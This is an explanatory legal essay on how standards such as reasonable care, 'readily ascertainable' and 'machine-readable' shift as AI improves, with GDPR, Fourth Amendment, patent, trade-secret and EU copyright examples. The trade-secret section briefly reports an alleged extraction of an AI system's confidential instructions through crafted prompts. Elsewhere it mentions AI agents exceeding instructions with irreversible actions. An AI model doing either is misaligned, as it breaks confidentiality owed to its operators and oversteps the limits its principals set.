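# Legal standards that demand more as AI improves: reasonableness, foreseeability, state of the art, and the alternative of fixed limits

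## How a law can demand more without being amended

Some laws set exact requirements, such as a speed limit or a filing deadline. Many others require people to act reasonably, guard against foreseeable harm or keep up with the state of the art, and a court or regulator decides afterwards what that required on the facts. Those facts change with technology. A precaution that no careful firm would have paid for one year may cost almost nothing the next, and a firm that still goes without it can then break a law whose text has not changed. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this old feature of law more pressing because it changes costs, dangers and available tools in many trades at once, often within months.

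### Fixed rules, standards and self-updating standards

A 55 mph speed limit is a fixed rule, or "bright line", which is a legal test whose content someone sets in advance, such as a number, a list, a deadline or a ban. The duty to drive safely is a standard, a legal test that gets its content only when someone applies it to the facts. A driver can obey the limit and still breach the duty. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) cites a Virginia statute that makes it reckless driving to exceed a reasonable speed for the conditions, whatever the posted limit, so driving at 50 mph in thick fog may be an offence.

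Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains that checking compliance with a fixed rule takes only simple questions of fact. Most drivers would rather have a posted limit than a ban on unreasonable speed. Montana tried a reasonableness test for speeding from 1995 to 1998. A standard calls for judgment. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a spill in a grocery store. The store must take reasonable care in the circumstances, rather than mop up within a fixed time such as three minutes, and conduct that was once reasonable can become unreasonable when circumstances change. For Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, the difference is timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and courts give a standard its content afterward. This difference has economic consequences for everyone who must draft, obey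 or enforce the law.

In AI policy, "standard" can also mean a published technical specification. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions and found that courts use these specifications too. But such a specification may be as fixed as a speed limit.

A self-updating standard demands more or less as outside facts (costs, knowledge, available technology) change, without any amendment. Gibson uses speed limits to show how far a test can depend on such facts. A limit of 55 stays at 55 even if everyone drives 70. At the other extreme, he imagines a limit that resets to the average speed of the past day's traffic, so it rises steadily if drivers keep going slightly over it. A duty to drive at a "safe" speed falls somewhere between, because it depends partly on what other drivers do and partly on studies of speed and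 accidents.

The benchmark of a reasonable person stays the same, but the actions it requires change as society's legitimate expectations change. Berz (2026) draws this distinction, which lawyers often blur, in a footnote to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

Tests of this kind appear throughout the law that applies to AI. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a careful person or firm would take in the circumstances. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, in many legal systems even if they were not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends this liability to software. As Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the directive judges whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable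 use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers data about identifiable people. Its coverage depends on how easily someone could identify them, so anonymous data can become personal again if identification gets easier. The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who build and deploy AI systems, and providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the most advanced level of capability at a given time, so a model that qualifies on its release stops qualifying as better ones appear.

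### The three inputs that AI changes

AI can alter the result of a self-updating standard by changing what a means or precaution costs, what people know can happen, or the comparator (whatever the law measures the defendant against).

Cost is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a safety check costs $50,000 a year and would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 million of damage. The Learned Hand test, an American approach to negligence, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The expected loss here is 0.01 × $2,000,000, or $20,000 a year, so under the test a careful firm may skip the check. If an AI tool does the same job for $5,000 a year, the firm would be negligent to skip it.

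AI can also make it easier to cause harm. If the check still costs $50,000 but attackers' better tools raise the yearly chance of an accident to 3%, the expected loss becomes $60,000. That is more than the check costs, so the firm must now pay for it. English courts weigh similar factors less mechanically. Berz lists the magnitude of the risk, the seriousness of the possible harm, the burden of precautions and the social utility of the conduct, and calls them a framework for judgment rather than a formula.

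Knowledge matters because negligence law does not hold people liable for dangers that nobody could have known about at the time, a defence that is lost once the danger becomes known. Blycha and colleagues argue that anyone deploying an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one) already knows or ought to know that it could cause harm by going beyond its instructions and doing something irreversible, because such incidents have been published. Reports of new kinds of attack have a similar effect. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, writes that in September 2026 Spain's data protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent had allegedly logged in successfully, discovered a vulnerability and accessed personal data in a connected sequence. Even if some details of the allegation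 turn out to be wrong, a security manager who reads it can no longer say that nobody had thought of such an attack.

Depending on the law, the standard for comparison may be what peers do or what the best technology achieves. Gibson imagines a doctor who is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected but orders an ultrasound anyway for fear of a lawsuit. If enough colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes ordinary practice, and a doctor who omits it falls below reasonable care. A doctor who wants a margin of safety against lawsuits must then add a biopsy. The requirement has risen without benefiting patients, so a rising standard does not prove that the extra care is worthwhile.

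How soon AI changes what the law requires depends on how a court reads the test. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, sets out several readings of the "reasonably prudent person" in American negligence law, including average conduct and the Learned Hand comparison of costs and benefits. If a court looks to average conduct, a new AI tool matters once most peers have adopted it. Under a cost-benefit reading, the tool matters as soon as it is cheap and good enough, even if nobody in the trade has bought it. Ordinary people seem to mix the two. In a survey that Patel and colleagues build on, Kevin Tobia asked more than two hundred people about thirteen legal scenarios and found that the amount they called reasonable tended to lie between what they thought average and what they thought ideal.

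### One clause at two dates

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the costs of implementation. A hypothetical online pharmacy installs security updates on its servers once a month.

Suppose that in December 2025 a pharmacy updates its software monthly, as most pharmacies of its size do, and that updating more often would mean hiring two more engineers. The pharmacy has no particular reason to expect an attack within days of a flaw becoming public. On those facts, a regulator could well find monthly updates appropriate.

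By October 2026, monthly disclosures of software vulnerabilities have doubled during the year, and half of the flaws that AI discovers lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). When flaws come to light at a steady rate, monthly updates leave each one open for about half a month on average. If the rate doubles for the pharmacy's software, so does the number of flaws open at any moment, and the pharmacy would have to update every fortnight to keep its old level of exposure. Suppose too that an AI service now tests and installs updates daily for a modest subscription, and that most competitors have signed up. Because the risk has risen, the precaution costs less and competitors have adopted it, monthly updates are now hard to defend under Article 32, even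 though its text has not changed.

The costs and the competitors' habits in this example are made up, and a real regulator would look closely at the pharmacy's own systems. The case is also easier than those in medicine, because every input supports the same conclusion. In 2019 Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once machine diagnosis proved superior, existing malpractice law would require it as the standard of care. Blycha and colleagues say more generally that where a duty depends on what is reasonably practicable or what a competent professional would do, using a tool becomes obligatory once it outperforms the human and is cost-efficient.

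Berz, writing seven years after Froomkin and colleagues, accepts that AI systems increasingly outperform clinicians at specific diagnostic tasks but rejects the conclusion that this alone obliges doctors to use them. She argues that a duty to use or follow such a system arises only when the doctor's institution has endorsed it and the doctor can learn enough about how it works to make an informed judgment about the patient. Good average results can also hide systematic harm to minority groups. Her argument allows for legal standards to change as AI improves, but performance figures alone cannot establish what the new standard requires.

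### How this differs from other legal change

Law also changes through acts that have an author and a date and leave a record. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes legal rules as updating "automatically" through the existing processes of enacting, amending and repealing laws and through accepted methods of interpretation. From the viewpoint of someone who has to comply, these changes are not automatic, because somebody has to make them.

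A legislature amends a law by passing new text. If voters tire of a 55 mph speed limit, their representatives can raise it to 65, and drivers will see the new number on the signs.

Legislatures also delegate to regulators the power to fill in or update some of the details. Australia required autonomous emergency braking in this way. The vehicle standard dates from 2020 and, as Blycha and colleagues record, applied to new models from 1 March 2023 and to all new light vehicles from 1 March 2025. Manufacturers therefore had years of notice. A general duty to design reasonably safe cars might have come to require the same brakes, but manufacturers could not have known in advance when it would.

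Giving that kind of notice takes time. Dickinson writes that procedural requirements, internal reviews and the prospect of litigation have slowed American rule-making, so the problem a regulation was written for may no longer exist by the time it takes effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds the same difficulty in standards for managing AI risk. Drafters must either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or use phrases like "state-of-the-art", which give users and auditors little guidance. The difficulty of keeping specific requirements current is one reason drafters are drawn to self-updating standards.

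Courts can change the law by changing what its words mean. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a police officer who was allowed to use a licence-plate database only for legitimate purposes but had searched it for personal reasons. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking statute from the 1980s, punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Lower courts had disagreed for years over whether that covered people who misused information they were entitled to obtain. As Dickinson recounts, the Court held by six votes to three that it did not. The text stayed the same, but conduct that had been criminal where courts read it broadly was no longer criminal.

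A new interpretation of a legal standard can look much like the old standard applied to new facts. Suppose a court finds a hospital negligent for not using an AI tool. One way to tell which has happened is to ask how the same court would have ruled a few years earlier if today's costs, knowledge and practice had already existed. If it would have reached the same result, the facts have changed. If it would have ruled for the hospital, the meaning of the law has changed, and the hospital's lawyers should argue about precedent as well as technology.

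Political scientists call a related process drift, which Galvin and Hacker define as a substantial change in a policy's effects without any change in the formal rules or their interpretation. If a minimum wage stays the same while prices rise, it buys less every year, but employers still owe the same number of dollars. Fixed rules are exposed to drift because, unlike self-updating standards, they don't change what people owe as circumstances change.

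That change is silent in the sense that the people affected get no vote, notice or judgment stating that the requirement is now higher, though the facts behind it may be widely reported. By this measure, the move to document-review software in litigation was not silent. Courts in the United States, England, Ireland and Victoria first approved software that helps lawyers sort documents. According to Blycha and colleagues, practice notes in Victoria and the Australian Federal Court then stated that the court would expect its use in large cases, so litigants could learn of the change by reading them.

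Without such a notice, people must work out the requirement for themselves. *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* defends standards on this ground, arguing that they guide people by directing them to use their own practical reasoning about what a situation calls for. Its main example is an Ohio statute on "reasonable speed" that came before the courts in *State v. Schaeffer* (1917). This fairly describes a driver who sees fog and slows down. The pharmacy has a harder job, because it must notice that disclosures have doubled, that its competitors have changed their practice, and that a subscription can now do the work of two engineers. It may receive no official statement on the point until there is a decision against it.

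## Recognising a test that moves with AI, and which way it moves

In December 2025 the online pharmacy could not have known what Article 32 would require ten months later, but it could have known that the requirement was likely to change. Anyone can find provisions of this kind by putting three questions to a statute, a contract or a line of cases:

1. Does the text point to a fact outside the law, such as a price, a habit or a level of skill?
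2. Can AI change that fact?
3. Who gains and who loses when it changes?

### Putting the questions to a text

Words such as "reasonable", "practicable", "ordinary", "appropriate" and "readily" usually mean that the answer to question 1 is yes. US patent law has some tests that move with AI and some that don't. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a natural person, so an AI system cannot qualify however capable it becomes. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), a review of recent policy at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), treats that ruling as a limit on whatever policy the office adopts. But whether an invention is too obvious to patent depends on what a skilled worker in the field could do, which changes as tools improve. Sometimes a court has added the words that determine whether a test moves,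 so reading the statute alone is not enough.

AI cannot change some outside facts. If judges interpret a constitution by what people thought when they adopted it, new software cannot change the answer. A rule can also set the date at which a fact is judged. Patent examiners judge obviousness as of the day the inventor filed, so a tool released in 2026 does not make an invention filed in 2015 obvious.

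The answer to question 3 depends on whether the phrase defines a duty or limits a right. "Reasonable care" defines a duty, so the person who owes it must do more when AI makes more care reasonable. In trade secret law, "readily ascertainable" limits a right. When AI makes more information easy to work out, the owner of the secret has less protection, but nobody has a new duty.

| Provision | Outside fact | Usual effect of AI | Who gains and who loses |
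|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: "reasonable care" | Cost of precautions; known dangers | Precautions get cheaper, dangers better known | Injured people gain; firms must do more |
| British safety law: "reasonably practicable" | Cost of a precaution set against the risk | Cost falls | Workers gain; employers must do more |
| GDPR: "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone | Time and money that identification takes | Both fall | People in the data gain; organisations holding it take on duties |
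| EU copyright: opting out of data mining by "machine-readable means" | What software can read | Software reads more, including ordinary prose | Authors gain; AI developers may have fewer works to use |
| US searches: a device "not in general public use" | How widely people use the device | Capable devices spread | Police gain; residents lose protection |
| US patents: obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art" | What an ordinary worker in the field can do | Ability rises | Competitors gain; inventors get fewer patents |
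| US patents: a description that lets "any person skilled in the art" make the invention | What an ordinary worker in the field can do | Ability rises | Inventors gain because they can explain less; readers get less detail |
| US trade secrets: not "readily ascertainable" | How hard the information is to work out | It gets easier | Rivals gain; owners lose protection |

Improvements in AI can also make a standard require less. In the earlier example, a careful firm had to buy the safety check once AI had cut its price to $5,000 a year. If another AI system then made accidents a tenth as likely, the expected loss would fall to $2,000 a year, and the firm could stop paying for the check.

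### Searches with a device that anyone can buy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police nearly always need a warrant to search a home. In January 1992, agents in Florence, Oregon, who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana pointed a thermal imager at his home from the street. The device, which turns infrared radiation into a picture of relative warmth, showed that the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house. That was consistent with the strong lamps that indoor growers use. A magistrate issued a warrant based partly on the scan, and the agents found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the scan itself was a search.

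The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could not otherwise have learned without physically entering it, "at least where" the technology is "not in general public use". The condition about entry is fairly stable. Better equipment does not change whether someone standing in the street without any could tell how warm a bathroom is. But whether a device is in general public use changes as people buy it.

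The majority in Kyllo wanted a line that was "not only firm but also bright", and worried about leaving homeowners "at the mercy of advancing technology". Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, replied that under this rule protection would disappear as soon as the device became common, and that the majority had given no hint of how common it had to be. Manufacturers had already made close to a thousand units of this imager and several thousand of its predecessor, and anyone could rent one by telephone from half a dozen national companies. Stevens called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy probably grows as intrusive equipment spreads, even though he would have allowed the scan.

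His objection looks stronger now that shops sell thermal cameras that plug into a phone. A prosecutor could argue that the same scan would no longer be a search. If a court agreed, residents would lose protection because other people had bought these cameras.

The best reply relies on the words "at least", which show that the majority decided only the case of an uncommon device and left open the case of a common one. In a footnote, the majority traced the factor to *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), in which police had looked into a backyard from a plane at 1,000 feet and the Court had reasoned that nobody could expect privacy from the air when flying was routine. Thermal imaging was plainly not routine in 2001, so the majority declined to re-examine the factor. A later court could drop the factor and still protect the home as before, without overruling *Kyllo*.

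AI could also weaken this protection without any new sensor. Both sides in *Kyllo* agreed that drawing an inference is not in itself a search, and the majority objected to the measurement of heat from the house. Suppose an AI system concluded from electricity bills, delivery records and street cameras, all lawfully obtained, that someone was growing marijuana in a back room. The police would have learned about the inside of a home, but their lawyers could say that the system had only reasoned about facts the police already had, and *Kyllo* offers the resident little help against that argument.

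### The skilled person in patent law

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. Under section 103 of the US patent statute, an inventor cannot get one if the invention would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker who knows the earlier publications and products in the field (the "prior art"). The more capable this person is assumed to be, the more inventions count as obvious.

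Courts have credited the skilled person with growing abilities before. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, in the mid-nineteenth century, the Supreme Court struck down a patent on clay and porcelain doorknobs because putting a known material to this use was the work of a skilful mechanic. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, recounts the legal scholar Jonathan Darrow's view that the skilled person has since changed from someone who could build a bicycle to someone who could design one and, in some recent cases, invent new bicycle technology. Darrow regretted the last step because he thought it weakened the incentive to invent.

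Abbott argues in *Everything Is Obvious*, a 2019 law review article, that AI must take the process further. Patents limit competition, so the law reserves them for advances that would not occur in the ordinary course of work. Once the average researcher in a field uses a machine that can invent, inventing becomes part of that ordinary course. If the law still judged inventions against a researcher without the machine, it would grant monopolies for routine output.

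US courts consider five factors in setting the level of skill: the problems the field encounters, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and its workers' education. Abbott would add a sixth, "technologies used by active workers". Once machines become the standard way to do research in a field, he would replace the skilled person with the machine. Applicants would have to disclose when a machine had done an inventor's work, so that the patent office could tell which fields had reached that stage. To judge obviousness, an examiner might check whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention easily enough. If machines keep improving, Abbott expects that every invention may one day be obvious to commonly used computers, which would end patents as they now exist. This does not alarm him, because innovation that costs little may not need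 patents.

The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked whether the skilled "person" must be human, how the office should find out which AI tools are in common use in a field, and whether a tool that searches every field at once undermines the rule that an examiner may cite only prior art related to the problem. It also asked about the duty to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. A more capable reader needs fewer instructions, so the same change that makes an invention too obvious to patent may make a thin description sufficient.

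The office also asked the public about a difficulty that AI-written documents raise. An invention is not new if an earlier publication describes it, provided a skilled person could have found that publication with reasonable diligence. AI can make publications either easier or harder to find. AI search makes more of them findable, but large numbers of machine-written disclosures that no human has read could make the relevant ones harder to find.

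The office announced no new practice in the request and does not seem to have adopted one since. By April 2026 the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page, its list of current guidance, covered inventorship, disclosure, and what subject matter qualifies for a patent, but had no entry on obviousness or the skilled person. The office did change its position on who counts as an inventor. In February 2024 it told examiners to check whether a person who used AI had contributed significantly to each claim in the application. In November 2025 it withdrew that guidance and classed AI as a tool comparable to laboratory equipment. IPWatchdog points out that the new guidance binds examiners but not the courts, or even the office's own appeal board.

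The comparison with laboratory equipment helps applicants who used AI, but it may also help their opponents. Patent law assumes that a skilled chemist has the usual equipment of a chemistry laboratory. If the office treats AI as laboratory equipment when it decides who invented something, it is hard to see why the skilled chemist should not have AI when the office decides what was obvious.

Some people who responded to an earlier consultation by the office argued the opposite, that AI should not affect the skilled person at all because AI systems are not "persons". This is a serious objection to Abbott's final step, in which the machine replaces the worker, because the statute says "person". It is a much weaker objection to his sixth factor, which only gives a human worker the tools that human workers use, because a worker who uses AI is still a person.

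Other commenters warned that AI had not yet reached every field, which is a reason to decide field by field. Having a tool also proves little about what it can do. In October 2025 the office began sending some applicants a list of up to ten earlier documents found by its own AI search. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of the ten he received were barely relevant and the other seven were irrelevant. By mid-April 2026 the office had received only 169 requests to join the programme, which had 3,200 places. One complaint cannot settle how good AI search is, and better systems may exist elsewhere, but a court should ask what ordinary workers' tools could actually do at the filing date.

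In Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a patent scholar responding to a draft of the article doubts that the level of skill matters as much as Abbott supposes, since few cases seem to depend on it. Abbott's reproduction test also needs someone to decide what problem to give the machine. If the hard part of an invention was noticing the problem, stating it reveals most of the answer, and choosing how to state it takes the human judgment that the test was supposed to remove.

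The same reply proposes an economic test of whether the invention would have appeared without a patent. The two tests can lead to different results for drugs. Many promising compounds are already obvious to try, and AI will add more, but a company will not pay for clinical trials unless it can charge enough afterwards to recover the cost. If the law refused a patent because a machine could have suggested the compound, patients might never get the drug. Abbott answers that governments have other ways to pay for innovation, which may be true, but a judge applying section 103 cannot create them.

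Perritt accepts that routine improvements will become obvious to a skilled person equipped with AI, but he thinks some inventions will stay patentable. He argues that AI can imitate Thomas Edison's patient experiments but cannot have the kind of sudden insight that gave Nikola Tesla his motor. This is a weak reason to expect that the test will stop getting stricter, because it relies on a permanent limit to what AI can do, and AI research in 2026 has made such a limit hard to believe in. It also revives the problems of the Supreme Court's old requirement of a "flash of creative genius". Abbott recounts that critics found that test vague and subjective, and that Congress abandoned it in 1952, providing that the way an invention was made should not count against a patent. Perritt can answer that he cares about whether the result was predictable, not how the inventor thought of it. But what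 a skilled person with current tools could have predicted also changes with AI.

### Secrets that a rival can work out

Inventors who cannot get a patent often keep the invention secret. *Gen AI*, a guide by the law firm Kilpatrick, sets out the US federal test for a trade secret. The information must be valuable because it is secret, the owner must protect it with "reasonable measures", and it must be neither "generally known" nor "readily ascertainable" by others through proper means. Proper means include taking a rival's product apart to see how it works.

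If a competitor could recover a paint maker's formula only with six months of laboratory work, the formula is probably a trade secret. Suppose an AI model then learns to predict recipes from a paint's published properties, so that a competitor can get the formula in an afternoon and confirm it with three test batches. A court could find that the formula is no longer a trade secret, even though the paint maker has leaked nothing. Law360, a legal news service, reports the same argument about a soft-drink formula that an AI system could produce from non-secret inputs. Courts have no settled measure of how much time or effort makes a formula "readily" ascertainable, so it is hard to say when the paint maker's protection would have ended.

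The loss may even help an employee who copied the formula from the safe. Because the phrase is part of the definition of a trade secret, the employee could argue that there was no secret to steal, since anyone with the right model could have worked out the formula. The employee might still have broken a contract, but the trade secret claim could well fail.

Owners can respond that even if AI makes information easy to take, the law still protects it from being taken by improper means. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a case in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, about bots that had collected millions of insurance quotes from a website. Members of the public could get the quotes one at a time, but the court treated automated collection on that scale as improper.

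How far this goes is uncertain. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its rival Pathway, alleging that Pathway had used specially written prompts to make the system reveal its confidential instructions. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the suit was dismissed after another company bought Pathway, so it produced no ruling on the question. In the guide's view, a court could treat such prompts as improper, especially where they break the website's terms of use, or as ordinary reverse engineering. The paint maker is in a worse position than OpenEvidence because its competitor bought a tin of paint, broke no terms and did not intrude on anyone's system.

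Judges' and jurors' attitudes to AI may slow the change for a while. Written Description (2025) reports a study by Joseph Avery, Mike Schuster and the blog's author which strongly suggests that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when a defendant used AI to get the information. If that holds in real trials, a competitor who uses AI takes an extra legal risk compared with one who does the same work by hand. But the bias affects how people judge the taking, so it helps an owner less once the whole trade can work out the formula and the question is whether any secret remains.

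In the dialogue that opens Perritt's article, an engineer hears that AI may make every invention obvious and decides that his company should give up on patents and rely on trade secrets. His friend, a patent lawyer, suggests that the company invent faster instead. Trade secrets may not work for long, since a model that makes an invention obvious may also make the secret easy to reconstruct.

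## Fixing the date whose technology counts

In October 1947 spinal anaesthetics paralysed two patients at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the courts found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Anaesthetists did not generally know of this danger until a textbook warned of it in 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal ruled against the patients. Lord Justice Denning wrote that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that hospitals that kept storing ampoules in phenol after the warning could not complain if a court found them negligent.

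The reference date is the date whose technology and knowledge a court or regulator uses to judge compliance. It decided *Roe*, because the same way of storing ampoules was acceptable in 1947 and negligent after 1951. With AI, a difference of a few months can have the same effect. A law can use at least five reference dates:

- The date of the conduct. Negligence law normally uses this one, as in *Roe*.
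- The date of sale. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 uses the day the manufacturer put the product into circulation.
- The date of each update. Under the EU rules that apply from December 2026, a manufacturer that can still update a product has to keep up with what people learn after the sale.
- The date of the harm. Some duties continue from day to day. If attackers broke into the online pharmacy in October 2026, a regulator would ask whether its security was appropriate then, not when it bought its servers.
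- The date of the judgment. A court that orders someone to stop doing something must consider today's technology, because the order governs the future. Anyone who holds supposedly anonymous data must also keep current tools in mind.

Courts rarely judge past conduct by what people know at the time of the trial, but the New Jersey Supreme Court did so in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982). Asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The court held that this was no defence to a failure-to-warn claim. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability would encourage safety research, and that juries would struggle to work out what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same court confined *Beshada* to its facts. It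 returned to judging manufacturers by what was knowable when they distributed the product, but required them to prove what that was. That seems right for warnings, since nobody can warn of an unknown danger. The argument about safety research has more force for AI, where the developer may be the only one with enough access to a model to study it properly.

### A photograph copied in 2021

Under a 2019 EU directive, people may copy works they can lawfully access in order to carry out text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and trends. Owners can refuse, but for works online the refusal counts only if it is "machine-readable". Germany's version of this rule is section 44b of its Copyright Act. The photographer Robert Kneschke relied on it when he sued LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes data for AI research.

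CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, describes how LAION built a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs in the second half of 2021, each consisting of a link to an online image and a description of it. LAION took links and descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It kept the links and descriptions that passed, but not the images. LAION downloaded one of the images, a preview of a photograph by Kneschke, from a stock photo agency's website. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, since at least January 2021 the agency's terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content.

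The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on section 60d, a separate exception for scientific research that owners cannot opt out of. In a remark that did not affect the result, it suggested that the agency's terms could count as machine-readable even though they were in plain English. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that the court thought the meaning of "machine-readable" depended on technical development, and that AI now lets programs interpret ordinary prose.

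The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 but disagreed with the lower court about the terms. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), this was the first ruling to deal in substance with what makes a reservation machine-readable in an AI context. The law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* notes that the judges accepted that the agency's wording covered LAION's automated download, even though it never mentioned text and data mining. But the reservation also had to be in a form that machines could interpret, not merely detect as text, and Kneschke had not shown that they could do so in the second half of 2021. The court therefore held that LAION could rely on section 44b as well as the research exception.

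The two courts reached different conclusions, but both thought that machine-readability depends on what machines can do. The appeal court considered what machines could do in the months when LAION made the copy. This is fair to LAION, which had to decide in 2021 whether it could download the picture and could not use software that did not yet exist.

The burden of proof mattered as much as the date. The court found only that Kneschke had not proved that a program in 2021 could understand the terms, not that no program could. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020. This language model could answer questions about a short passage of text, so a better-prepared claimant might have been able to use it as evidence. LAION could have replied that ordinary crawlers (programs that visit websites automatically) did not include such a model, and that running one on every site would have cost too much.

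Suppose, using invented figures, that a crawler visits a million websites and that having a model read each site's terms cost 40 cents in 2021 and a twentieth of a cent in 2026. The total falls from $400,000 to $500. A machine could read the terms in both years, but a small association could afford it only in 2026. A law that refers to the best machine in existence would treat plain-language terms as machine-readable earlier, perhaps by several years, than one that refers to the tools crawlers ordinarily use.

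### The same words in December 2026

If a company downloaded the same preview image today, a court would have to ask what machines can do in December 2026, even though neither the agency's terms nor section 44b has changed. Current language models can follow documents far harder than a list of website restrictions, so the photographer would have a much stronger case if the court used the Hamburg judges' approach. A commercial developer also could not normally use the research exception, so it might lose where LAION won.

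LAION's dataset contains links instead of pictures, so anyone training an image model with it must download the pictures again. Each download is a new copy with its own reference date, so LAION's court win over a copy it made in 2021 does not protect a company that follows the same link in 2026.

Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, understands the Hamburg appeal ruling to require that automated systems can reliably find, interpret and apply a reservation, so improvements in interpreting text may not be enough. A crawler that goes straight to an image's address, for example, may never open the page that contains the terms.

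The EU's highest court may soon rule on plain-language terms in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian publisher's claim about Google's Gemini chatbot. One of the court's advisers gave his view on 3 November 2026 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). He considered the questions about AI training hypothetical and warned that his views on such matters were sometimes provisional, but he still discussed refusals. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that he accepted robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone on a website, and thought that website terms could also suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

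If the judges adopt that condition, they will apply the standard according to what crawlers in use can do, not what the best model in a laboratory can do. But AI companies run many of the crawlers, and a company could keep its crawler unable to read prose even though a suitable model was cheap. A court could prevent this by asking what a crawler could reliably understand with tools its operator could readily have added.

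A court can also avoid the problem by requiring reservations to take a particular form. In *DPG Media v Knowledge Exchange*, the Amsterdam District Court held in October 2024 that a reservation for online content needs technical means such as metadata or tags, according to a University of Oxford (2025) law blog. Under that reading, plain-language terms fail in both 2021 and 2026, so the date hardly matters. The European Commission could reach a similar result by requiring particular opt-out mechanisms. Writing on behalf of a technology industry group, Wham (2026) opposes that in *Copyright & AI*, arguing that ineffective mechanisms would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive.

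Kneschke has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy but left open whether an exception justified it. He also said the court must refer any open questions about the EU directive to the European Court of Justice, which would delay a final answer. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from 23 November, gives the decision date as 17 December 2026. The court could also rule for LAION on the research exception alone, without deciding what machines could read in 2021.

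### Defects that nobody could have found

The 1985 directive made producers liable without fault but allowed a development-risk defence. A producer was not liable if it proved that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect. Member states could omit the defence from national law, and Finland and Luxembourg did.

The United Kingdom's version of the defence referred to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission objected that this would excuse a producer whenever the rest of its industry was equally ignorant. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, and not on the industry's habits or what the individual producer knew. The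 knowledge must, however, have been accessible at the time. The Commission still lost, because it had not shown that British courts would apply the wording contrary to the directive.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court in that case, explained accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the discovery. The example is less persuasive now because software can find an online article and translate it in seconds. A manufacturer that sells a product in 2027 will struggle to argue that a published result was inaccessible because of its language, though an article that exists only on paper in one library may still be. AI can therefore weaken the defence by making existing discoveries easier to find, even if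 science itself has not advanced.

An English judge narrowed the defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a claim by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but had no way to tell which bags did. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag.

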